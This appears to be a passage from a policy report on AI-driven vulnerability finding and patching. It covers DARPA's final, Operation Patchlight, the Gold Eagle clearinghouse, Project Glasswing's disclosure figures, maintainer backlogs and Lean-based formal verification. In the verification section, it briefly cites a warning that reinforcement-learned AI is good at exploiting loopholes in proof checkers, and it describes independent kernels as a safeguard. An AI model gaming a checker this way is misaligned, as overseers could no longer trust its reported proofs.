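The seven teams spent $359,000 of the $945,000 available to them during the final, with $82,000 going to language models and the rest to cloud computing. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. That average is much lower than the cost of a patch because it counts a verdict on someone else's warning the same as a fix.

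The number of successes also looks inflated. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but the study's accuracy figures imply only about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, or roughly $830 each. DARPA probably counted repeated proofs of the same flaw. Teams submitted 2,519 proofs in all, and Lacrosse, which finished last, generated more than 1,200 for one flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

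For hardening, the cost per correct patch is a more useful measure. Dividing each team's total cost by its number of correct patches gives about $3,300 for Team Atlanta, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $1,600 for Theori. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws and of all failed attempts, but not a maintainer's time to review the patch. They are close to the $3,000 that IFP assumes it costs to fix a flaw, so the competition doesn't support the claim that AI had made fixes almost free by 2025.

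They also leave out the cost of development. The competition's prizes came to more than $29 million, about 80 times what the teams spent on running their systems in the final. It would be unfair to charge all of that to 43 patches, since anyone can now reuse the systems. But a government repeating the exercise on different kinds of software would need to budget more than $152 per success.

### The help the systems had

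The organizers supplied every scored project with instructions for building it automatically and at least one harness, for a total of 301 harnesses across 24 projects. They did not score five other tasks, which had no harness. A neglected library may have neither build instructions nor a harness, and a person or another AI system would have to write both before the search could begin.

Planted flaws can also be easier to fix than real ones. A few were artificial backdoors that the organizers had labeled with the word "flag," so a system only had to delete them. Even so, the results on Java flaws are encouraging for find-and-patch. The systems found and patched many flaws that let an attacker reach forbidden files or run forbidden commands, and rewriting the code in Rust wouldn't automatically prevent such flaws.

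No task required a rewrite or formal verification. A "proof of vulnerability" is an input that makes a program misbehave, so it shows only that one flaw exists. The final therefore gives no direct evidence about IFP's plan to translate whole libraries.

### From the competition to real projects

All seven teams released their systems as open source, but more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable" outside the original teams. The systems relied on the competition's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Three teams had since released versions that run on a single computer. One of them, Trail of Bits (2025), says its system, Buttercup, works on a laptop.

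Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running the systems locally and combining their best parts. Most of the team works at Georgia Tech, so the criticism also applies to their own university's winning system, Atlantis. After moving Atlantis to the framework, they found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects.

DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and DARPA had paid them $830,000.

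DARPA doesn't appear to have published how many of the 83 flaws have been fixed. The closest figures, from Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, cover later work by individual teams and may include some of the 83. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, had found 62 flaws, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta had found 25, with nine fixed and fixes in progress for eight more. In total, 45 of the 87 flaws had been fixed, or just over half.

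The real flaws from the final show why the rest can take time. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, had the firm Ada Logics check each one before anyone contacted the maintainers. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates it received, but some didn't need a report because a few projects had already fixed the code and others didn't regard the behavior as a security problem. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a document. A system that had read this warning could have prevented the unnecessary work, and Woeste suggests that future systems should check a project's documentation first.

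Getting companies to use the systems has been harder. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some companies think their own security staff are enough, while others are interested but can't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in partnership with the US health department. It had to build a new system because the software in such devices usually comes without source code.

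Andrew Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, expects infrastructure companies to benefit even if they never use the systems, because their suppliers build many of the same open-source packages into equipment. The companies will benefit only if suppliers adopt the fixed versions and the companies then install them. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, but companies with heavily customized equipment often struggle to test patches, and some can't install them at all.

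## Public money to find and patch flaws: Operation Patchlight and Gold Eagle

DARPA's competition paid mostly for building tools and only a little for using them on real software. In August 2025, the month of the final, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, proposed in *Operation Patchlight* that the US pay to use such tools on real software on a far larger scale. He asked for $2.4 billion over three years, about 24 times the budget of the Great Refactor. Government, philanthropy and industry could share the cost.

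The plan's first half, "Fix," would use AI to find and patch flaws in open-source code. Its second half, "Empower," would pay for AI tools that help the people who run hospitals, power plants and other critical infrastructure to install those patches. Brundage cites an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. That is far longer than the median of 43 days that Verizon found for companies in general, even allowing for the difference between an average and a median.

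### Why the market leaves flaws in place

Brundage calls open-source security a classic market failure. An attacker can make millions from one ransomware attack, while the benefit of fixing a flaw is spread across everyone who uses the code.

Suppose a thorough search of a library costs $50,000 and would save each of 10,000 companies an expected loss of $1,000. Together they would gain $10 million, or 200 times the cost, but no single company would gain enough to pay for the search. An attacker who could extort $1 million from one of them would profit from paying for the same search.

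Cheaper AI weakens this argument somewhat. If the search cost $500, any of the companies could justify it alone, though someone would still have to review the patch and release it. Companies have launched several patching efforts this year, and Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, thinks the government needn't step in at all, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). But some of these efforts exist to serve paying customers, which is how a Red Hat engineer describes Lightwell, the company's project with IBM, in Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). A neglected library that no customer asks about could still go unfixed.

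The second market failure is that few security startups build tools for defenders at small organizations. A small hospital or water company may have one administrator looking after all its systems, and startups would rather sell to large corporations that buy many licenses.

### Where the $2.4 billion would go

Open-source fixes would get $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. Non-profits would use the money to search the most heavily used projects for flaws with AI and to generate patches. They would also pay people to choose the projects, check the results and contact maintainers.

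The three top teams in DARPA's final spent between $1,600 and $3,300 per correct patch. At those rates, $1.4 billion would buy between 420,000 and 880,000 patches, at least four times the number of flaws VulnCheck counted in the first ten and a half months of 2026. DARPA's costs leave out human review, so the real number would be lower. Even so, AI usage is unlikely to limit the plan, though maintainers' time might. Brundage doesn't list paying maintainers to review and merge patches among the plan's activities, although the general wording would allow it. Without that pay, volunteers would get many more patches but no more time to review them.

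Brundage's main example of an organization to fund is Alpha-Omega, a grant program that pays for security work at important open-source projects. It is part of the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and already has a system for sorting reported flaws. Its past funding was in the low millions, so even a tenth of the first $100 million would have been a lot for it to spend in under five months. Brundage hopes that large commitments would attract new people to the field. Attracting them would take time, which is a good reason to start small, but starting small also puts 71% of the open-source money in 2027, well after Mythos Preview appeared.

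Brundage says the plan can grow or shrink with its budget, but that half-measures would be "lost in the noise." Both can be true if a smaller budget covers fewer libraries just as thoroughly. Removing half the flaws in a library may barely reduce an attacker's chance of finding one. So $100 million would probably do more good spent on thorough work on a hundred libraries than spread over ten thousand.

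The remaining $1 billion would go to companies and non-profits that build tools for infrastructure defenders. Brundage imagines an AI assistant that works over email and chat like a colleague. When a patch clashes with a hospital's other software, the assistant would suggest ways to fix the conflict and write the documentation. This could save an overworked administrator a lot of time, but it would help less with medical devices, where the hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to change the software. An assistant that can change a hospital's software would also be an attractive target for attackers.

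### The bargain with AI companies

AI companies would give key maintainers early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. Some companies might provide credits or premium accounts, while others might run an unreleased system on codebases that outsiders recommend. Infrastructure defenders would get free or discounted AI worth at least $1 billion a year at list prices for five years. That is more than twice the plan's direct funding, but it would cost the companies much less because they sell AI usage at a profit. In return, the government could offer favors such as faster approval of data center sites.

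Early access is the part of the plan that most directly helps defenders get ahead of attackers, because maintainers could use a model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. But a company that delays a model's release loses sales and may fall behind competitors, so the favors it receives have to be worth more than what it loses.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing without such a deal. Its credits came to at most a tenth of what Brundage wanted from the industry each year. The nine-week head start was long enough to find many flaws, but too short to patch hospital equipment that takes 491 days to update.

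### What fixing nearly everything might cost

The $2.4 billion is a budget, and Brundage doesn't derive it from the amount of work to be done. A rough calculation puts the cost of using AI to fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software at $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from $31 million to $168 billion. These estimates come from a small statistical model that an AI wrote and a person adjusted.

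The top of that interval is about 5,400 times the bottom. Ranges like this come from multiplying guesses, and the cost here depends on three: how much code is worth searching, how many flaws there are per thousand lines, and how much it costs to find and fix each one. If the high guess for each is about 140 times the low guess, and the three are independent, their product has an interval about this wide.

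Patchlight's $1.4 billion for open-source fixes is close to the median, but the interval is so wide that this means very little. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval fairly well, $1.4 billion would have about a 45% chance of being enough, and doubling it would raise the chance only to about 56%.

The model's average, about $140 billion, is even less useful as a budget. It is 74 times the median because a few extremely expensive scenarios pull it up. No government would have to pay that much, since it could stop once finding the next flaw cost more than it was worth.

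The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up the project, paying supervisors and reviewers, and testing the patches. Review could be the largest of these costs, because many patches in the DARPA study passed the automatic checks but were still wrong. The estimate also omits complicated flaws that arise only when different programs interact. Hardware flaws are a further problem. Software can work around some of them, such as the processor flaw Spectre, but the workarounds often slow the computer. Waiting for cheaper AI would reduce the total, but attackers would get the cheaper AI too.

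The analysis behind the calculation also covers who would pay. Google's $600,000 for open-source fuzzing drew attention at the time but is about one three-thousandth of the median estimate. The EU's Next Generation Internet program put roughly €340 million into open-source software between 2018 and 2025, but about €250 million of that came in the first three years and only €27 million in the last three. The program supports open-source software in general, so only part of its spending could count as hardening.

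### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten months after Brundage's proposal. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to collect reports of flaws, sort them and pass them to people who can act on them. The clearinghouse would also coordinate who scans which software, look for flaws itself, and help to prioritize and distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

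The order provided no new money. It directed the White House budget office to check within 30 days whether existing grant programs had funds for developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. This review did not cover patching or installation, which Brundage considered just as important.

The order calls for agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Developers could let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Those partners could include open-source maintainers, but the order doesn't mention them. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. These are the defenders Brundage had in mind, though the order sets no amount and offers AI companies nothing in exchange.

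The government could also take away access to AI models. In the same month, it forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline over security worries, then relented weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Defenders who rely on a model for urgent repairs would have to plan for losing access to it.

### How Gold Eagle works

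On July 14, twelve days after the deadline, the administration announced that the clearinghouse was running under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury hosts it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. The White House (2026) said it would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government" and announced no new funding.

Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software and AI then analyze and rank the reports for CERT/CC, the institute's coordination center. CERT/CC can arrange a coordinated disclosure, which gives the maintainer private notice and time to prepare a fix before the public learns of the flaw. Officials told The Record that government and industry engineers would also help fix flaws, and that the search for them would use closed models such as Mythos.

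Gold Eagle is also meant to stop participants from searching the same code twice. Poireault reports that Linus Torvalds complained in May about researchers using the same AI tools to report the same Linux flaws. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle can coordinate only its participants, and that other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's searches.

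Four and a half months after Gold Eagle's launch, there is little evidence to judge it by. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and prioritizing flaws, but neither the White House nor CISA appears to have published how many flaws it has received or how many of them now have patches. In August, a CISA fact sheet described Gold Eagle as software for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication" of reports. The order's mandate is much broader and includes distributing patches.

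A shortage of analysts could explain the narrower description. Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have the funding to handle a program this size, so reports might wait weeks or months for review. The security firm Mandiant found in March that patches already trailed exploits by an average of seven days. Luta Security compares a clearinghouse without the staff and procedures to act on reports to "an organism without a digestive system." Luta has an interest in this argument because it advises organizations on such procedures, but more reports do need more people to handle them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported in October that CISA was also losing Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws.

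Gold Eagle might do more good by telling people which patches matter. Attackers exploit very few of the known flaws, and the government's intelligence on hostile states and criminal gangs could help it guess which ones. Gold Eagle could also advise operators who can't patch old industrial systems on other ways to protect them. When users write their own patch for a version that the maintainers no longer support, it could tell others about the patch. Even Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs its own patching program, thinks this kind of warning is an important job for government.

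### Trust, secrecy and the law

Several experts object to the Treasury's leading role. The choice has some logic, since big banks were among the first users of Mythos, and Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks were finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix. But researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Stamos would rather restaff CISA, which Congress gave this role before the administration cut the agency back.

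Storing unpatched flaws in one place is also dangerous, because an attacker who would normally have to break into many separate projects to collect that many might only need to break into VINCE. At the launch, officials were still working out how to distribute the information without leaks. Companies have to weigh that risk before they share anything, and they don't know who else is taking part because the administration hasn't named its partners. Anthropic has said it would join.

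The companies also want protection from lawsuits. Gold Eagle depends on liability protections in a 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress had extended only through September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. The administration asked for a ten-year extension, and one official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal.

### What the government never funded

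| | Operation Patchlight | Executive order and Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source fixes | $1.4 billion, 2025–2027 | No new money announced |
| Tools for infrastructure defenders | $1 billion in grants | A search for existing grant money, for detection only |
| Early access to models | For key open-source maintainers | For the government, then "trusted partners" |
| AI for infrastructure defenders | At least $1 billion a year from companies | Help with access, no amount set |
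| Incentive for AI companies | Favors such as faster data center approval | None in the order |
| Sorting reported flaws | Non-profits such as Alpha-Omega | VINCE and CERT/CC |

Gold Eagle coordinates many separate searches for flaws, which Brundage's plan barely considers. Coordination has become more useful now that so many organizations are running similar models over the same code, but it costs less than the rest of the work. Brundage wanted to spend most of the money on finding and fixing flaws and on tools to install the fixes, and the government has announced no program on that scale for either.

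Alpha-Omega did get more money, from industry. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage together. This is a big increase for organizations used to working with a few million dollars, but only about 4% of what Brundage wanted to spend on open-source fixes in 2026. Quintin argues that companies should give open-source projects people as well as money. An engineer on loan could review patches straight away, whereas a project with a grant would first have to find someone to hire.

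## The patching campaigns of 2026 and the limits of maintainers

Project Glasswing has tried find-and-patch on far more real software than DARPA's competition did. Its partner organizations, about 50 in May and many more since, use Anthropic's models to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without telling anyone.

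Organizations fixing their own code moved quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. When Anthropic published those figures on May 22, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they could change their own code directly, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

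### From candidate to patch

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude identifies, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends maintainers some findings without this review, often because they have asked for every finding.

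Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage on a public dashboard:

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainer replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
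| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports had gone to 281 projects by May (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) and to 680 by November. The May figures cover only Claude Mythos Preview, while the November figures cover all Claude models.

Some of these labels can make progress look greater than it is. "Confirmed" includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic counts the findings that maintainers replied to, which can include rejections, but has no count of those they accepted. On the dashboard, "patched" means that maintainers have released a fix, but in the glossary it means only that a patch has "landed." A patch can land in a project's code weeks before it appears in a version that users can install, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

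The first bottleneck is review. By November the firms had examined only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had reported. Some of those were already known, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

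The second bottleneck is the maintainers. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). They seem to have been dealing with the most serious flaws first, which is sensible when there isn't time for all of them. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 14% that had been patched by then, so it would rise as slower patches came in.

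### 217 fixes or 629

On November 9, VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, Garrity counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure." Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

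The two counts nearly agree on how many findings were reported. Adding 217 and 4,866 gives 5,083, four fewer than on Anthropic's dashboard. They differ on how many of those findings maintainers have patched. Cornelißen compared the two and found that 217 findings have the status "fixed" in the ledger, whereas Anthropic knows of patches for 629. The other 412 are probably among Garrity's 4,866. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic normally keeps a flaw's details private for about 45 days after a patch so that users have time to update.

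I would put the number of patched flaws at 629, though this is Anthropic's own count. The total could be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It could also overstate Glasswing's contribution. VulnCheck found in June that some patches in the ledger were older than Anthropic's report, and in one OpenSSL case another company, AISLE, had supplied the fix first.

The larger problem is what to divide the fixes by. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives a misleadingly low 0.6%, because 87% of the candidates had never reached a maintainer and many may not be real flaws. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported findings gives a more reasonable 12%, but this is still too pessimistic because many of the reports were recent. The ledger listed only about 2,300 reported findings when VulnCheck checked it in September, so more than half of the November total seems to have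 been less than two months old, and maintainers normally get 90 days.

Mixing dates can also overstate the patch rate. Dividing November's 629 patches by May's 1,596 reports gives 39%, but many of those patches were for flaws that Anthropic reported after May. A news article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), makes a similar mistake when it gives the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13% of the 5,276 valid ledger entries. They are 92% of those entries and 13% of all the candidates.

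A proper fix rate would be the share of flaws reported in one period, such as June, that had a patch within 90 days. Anthropic doesn't publish this, but even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may be duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, but this is still evidence of a backlog, even leaving out the many flaws reported in the fall.

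Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That might be true, but the number would also be low if the campaign got flaws fixed before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't show whether Glasswing has failed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic benefits if people think its models find important flaws.

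Some of the early suspicion came from the lack of detail. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about finding so many flaws when almost none had a patch. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the full description. Once the description is published, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. The hash can't show whether a finding is real while its description is still secret.

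### What maintainers have to deal with

In August, OpenSSL's developers told Poireault that they were receiving roughly 70 security reports and inquiries a month, up from about nine. A maintainer of the image library ImageMagick says that reading and understanding one report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 70 reports would take 35 to 70 hours a month, compared with about nine hours at most before the increase. Seventy hours is almost half of a full-time job, and that doesn't include writing fixes.

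Many reports are also duplicates. According to Linus Torvalds, duplicates of the kind that Gold Eagle is meant to prevent had made the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" by May. Anthropic has also sent maintainers duplicates of its own findings. It had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by October 8, according to Poireault's article on Glasswing, but its count had fallen to 3,225 by November 2. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports they didn't need, more than the number of flaws they had patched.

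Severity ratings cause extra work too, because maintainers who can't fix everything use them to decide where to start. Anthropic's outside firms gave the same rating as Claude 88% of the time, and both rated about three quarters of the findings high or critical. But Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic fairly points out that many projects have their own rules for severity, which Claude doesn't see, but maintainers still have to correct the ratings.

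Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl shows how the problem has changed. In January 2026, he ended curl's paid bug bounty because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. In May, curl's developers spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and confirmed only one, a low-severity flaw. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF says Stenberg has since turned "180 degrees" and now sees AI as useful for finding vulnerabilities.

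Better reports haven't solved the workload problem, though. Since October 26, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what its developers call an "avalanche" of reports. This spares the developers the work of coordinating each fix in private and lets anyone help. Attackers can also read about a flaw as soon as the developers do, which is probably acceptable for minor flaws if the reporter has judged the severity correctly.

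In November, Stenberg reported on 34 of 45 findings that Anthropic had sent to curl. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. According to Garrity, these findings came from OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings without human review. They therefore aren't among the reviewed findings that Anthropic claims are 94% real, though Garrity uses them to question that claim. They do show how much checking the outside firms had been doing for maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, a condition few neglected libraries would meet.

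Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations and a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits. The credits could pay for sorting reports and drafting patches, but not for a volunteer to take a day off work to decide whether a patch is right.

### Sending the fix with the report

Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, tries to take more of the work away from maintainers. Trail of Bits' engineers use OpenAI's models to search for flaws, throw out false alarms, and then write fixes with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week the engineers submitted 64 pull requests to 19 projects and filed 51 public issues. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests (58%), and 19 of the issues (37%) were closed with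 a fix.

This is quick work, but the 58% merge rate isn't the share of vulnerabilities fixed, because the pull requests also include new tests, security checks for future code and even features that maintainers had wanted for some time. The public count leaves out flaws that the engineers had reported privately, which are likely to include the most serious ones. The projects had also agreed to take part, so their maintainers presumably had some time to respond, whereas a library whose only maintainer has stopped answering email would probably merge none of the pull requests.

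The engineers didn't always need to supply the fix. They privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. An active project with a clear report can evidently fix problems in much less than the conventional 90 days.

Patch the Planet also produced work that will remain useful after the week. GPT-5.5-Cyber, given only the goal of finding remotely exploitable flaws, built a complete fuzzing setup for a widely reviewed C library in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. The organizers of DARPA's final had supplied the fuzzing harnesses, so this result removes one of the doubts about using such systems on projects that have none.

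Trail of Bits recommends that maintainers who get their reports from elsewhere write down what the project counts as a vulnerability and how it rates severity. Without such guidance, the models tended to rate everything critical. A file telling the models which documents to read made their reports much more accurate. This is a one-time job of perhaps a few hours for a maintainer, but it helps only if the people sending reports have their models read the file.

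### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft put most of their effort into checking findings. Their pilot used MDASH, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes as a system of more than 100 specialized AI agents that look for flaws, debate them and try to prove them exploitable. The pilot produced thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects, which people and software then cut to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

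According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), GitHub's security team removed duplicates after the scan, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it before anyone contacted the maintainers. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release.

The 56% is well above Glasswing's 12%, and careful checking is probably part of the reason. However, all six projects receive money from a GitHub security fund, and some, such as Express and Netty, are well known, so they may have more capacity than most of the 680 projects in Glasswing. Cornelißen's own, much smaller service also checks every finding before reporting it, and according to the service, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The three campaigns covered different projects and periods,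 so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to checking. A better test would be to send the same projects a random mix of checked and unchecked reports.

The human checking took about two days per project. At that pace, the same seven researchers would need almost five and a half years to cover 680 projects, so matching Glasswing's reach within a year would take about six such teams. A company the size of Microsoft could afford that, and it is far less than Brundage wanted to spend. But much of the money would be wasted if maintainers couldn't keep up with the fixes. One of Netty's maintainers says fixing is now the hard part and depends entirely on how much time the maintainers have.

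Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix in a released version, the figure that matters to users. Some projects wait to combine several changes in one release, and the delay grows when software contains other software. According to a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarized in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), each component of an application may need its own patch and release, one after another. If five components form a dependency chain and each takes two weeks to release an update, a fix at the bottom takes ten weeks to reach the application at the top.

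### The coalitions

Companies and foundations announced at least five joint efforts between May and July to help with the backlog.

| Effort | Led by | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Fixes for the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use |
| Athena | Chainguard | A company-run patching program |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordination of fixes between organizations |
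| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | A shared effort for financial companies |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | A wider industry alliance to speed up fixes with AI |

Lightwell had fixed 400 vulnerabilities by October 6, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). This kind of work is fast because a company can repair the versions its customers use without waiting for the original maintainers. It also spares volunteers from fixing old versions they no longer care about. But everyone else benefits only if the fix also goes into the main project, where a maintainer still has to review it. Akrites is more promising for getting fixes into the main project, because coordinating them could save maintainers from answering several companies about the same flaw.

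### When a flaw leaks before the patch

All of these campaigns depend on coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret while the maintainers test a fix, look for related mistakes and warn large users to be ready. A leak lets attackers start work during that period, even if it includes no technical details. Someone who hears only that a particular program has a critical flaw has good reason to spend a lot of money searching it with AI.

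PHP faced such a leak in October 2026. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit the language and reported two critical flaws. PHP released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word had leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which gave them time to patch but shut out some of their users.

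By October 26, five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation at that point. Large sites with staff on call could install a patch within hours, but a company that took the median 43 days would have remained exposed until December 3.

On November 2, Anthropic knew of no patch for about 4,450 of the flaws Glasswing had reported. Most are surely less serious than PHP's, and the maintainers may have fixed some of them quietly. Anthropic, the project's maintainers and sometimes an outside firm have to keep each unfixed flaw secret until somebody finds the time to write a patch.

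## Proof projects on deployed code: zlib, WireGuard and Signal

Formal verification can rule out even flaws that nobody has found, but it used to take far too much work for most software. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). AI has reduced that work enough for several groups to try proofs on some of the world's most widely used software. But a proof may not cover the code that people run, so the first thing to check is which code it covers.

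### How AI writes a proof and a computer checks it

Most of these projects use Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical theorems and proofs. The work has four steps:

1. Model the code. Someone writes the program in Lean, translates it into Lean, or describes in Lean what each processor instruction does.
2. State a theorem about the model. This is the specification.
3. Let the AI search for a proof. After each step Lean displays what is left to prove, so the AI can back out of a dead end.
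4. Run the proof through Lean's kernel, a checker of a few thousand lines, which accepts it only if every step follows.

ImperialViolet gives a small example from a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. One kind of block holds a single byte for the program to repeat, which the program reads from position 0. If the block were empty, a C program would read memory outside it, and a Rust program would halt. In Lean, the programmer proved that such a block always contains exactly one byte, so the program doesn't need to check while it runs.

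Language models then proved a harder theorem about the table that the decompressor uses to decode symbols, part of which is that every entry leads to a valid next entry. Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the code that builds the table, because its original form was awkward to reason about. Such a change does no harm in a new program, but if the code is already deployed, someone has to get users to install the new version.

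Because the kernel checks every step, nobody has to trust the AI or even read its proof. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), of Runtime Verification, use two AI provers on cryptographic code this way. A reliable kernel spares a project the Great Refactor's worst problem, that people can't review so much AI-written code. But the kernel must be free of loopholes. In *Why Lean?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quotes a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that AI trained by reinforcement learning is very good at finding such backdoors. As a safeguard, several people have written their own kernels in different languages. Lean (2026) describes a public site that runs these kernels side by side, so that a disagreement reveals a bug in one of them.

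Lean's kernel checks a proof, but a person has to read the theorem and decide whether it covers what users care about. Lean also lets a programmer fill a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, or add an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to list automatically.

### zlib: a proof about a new program

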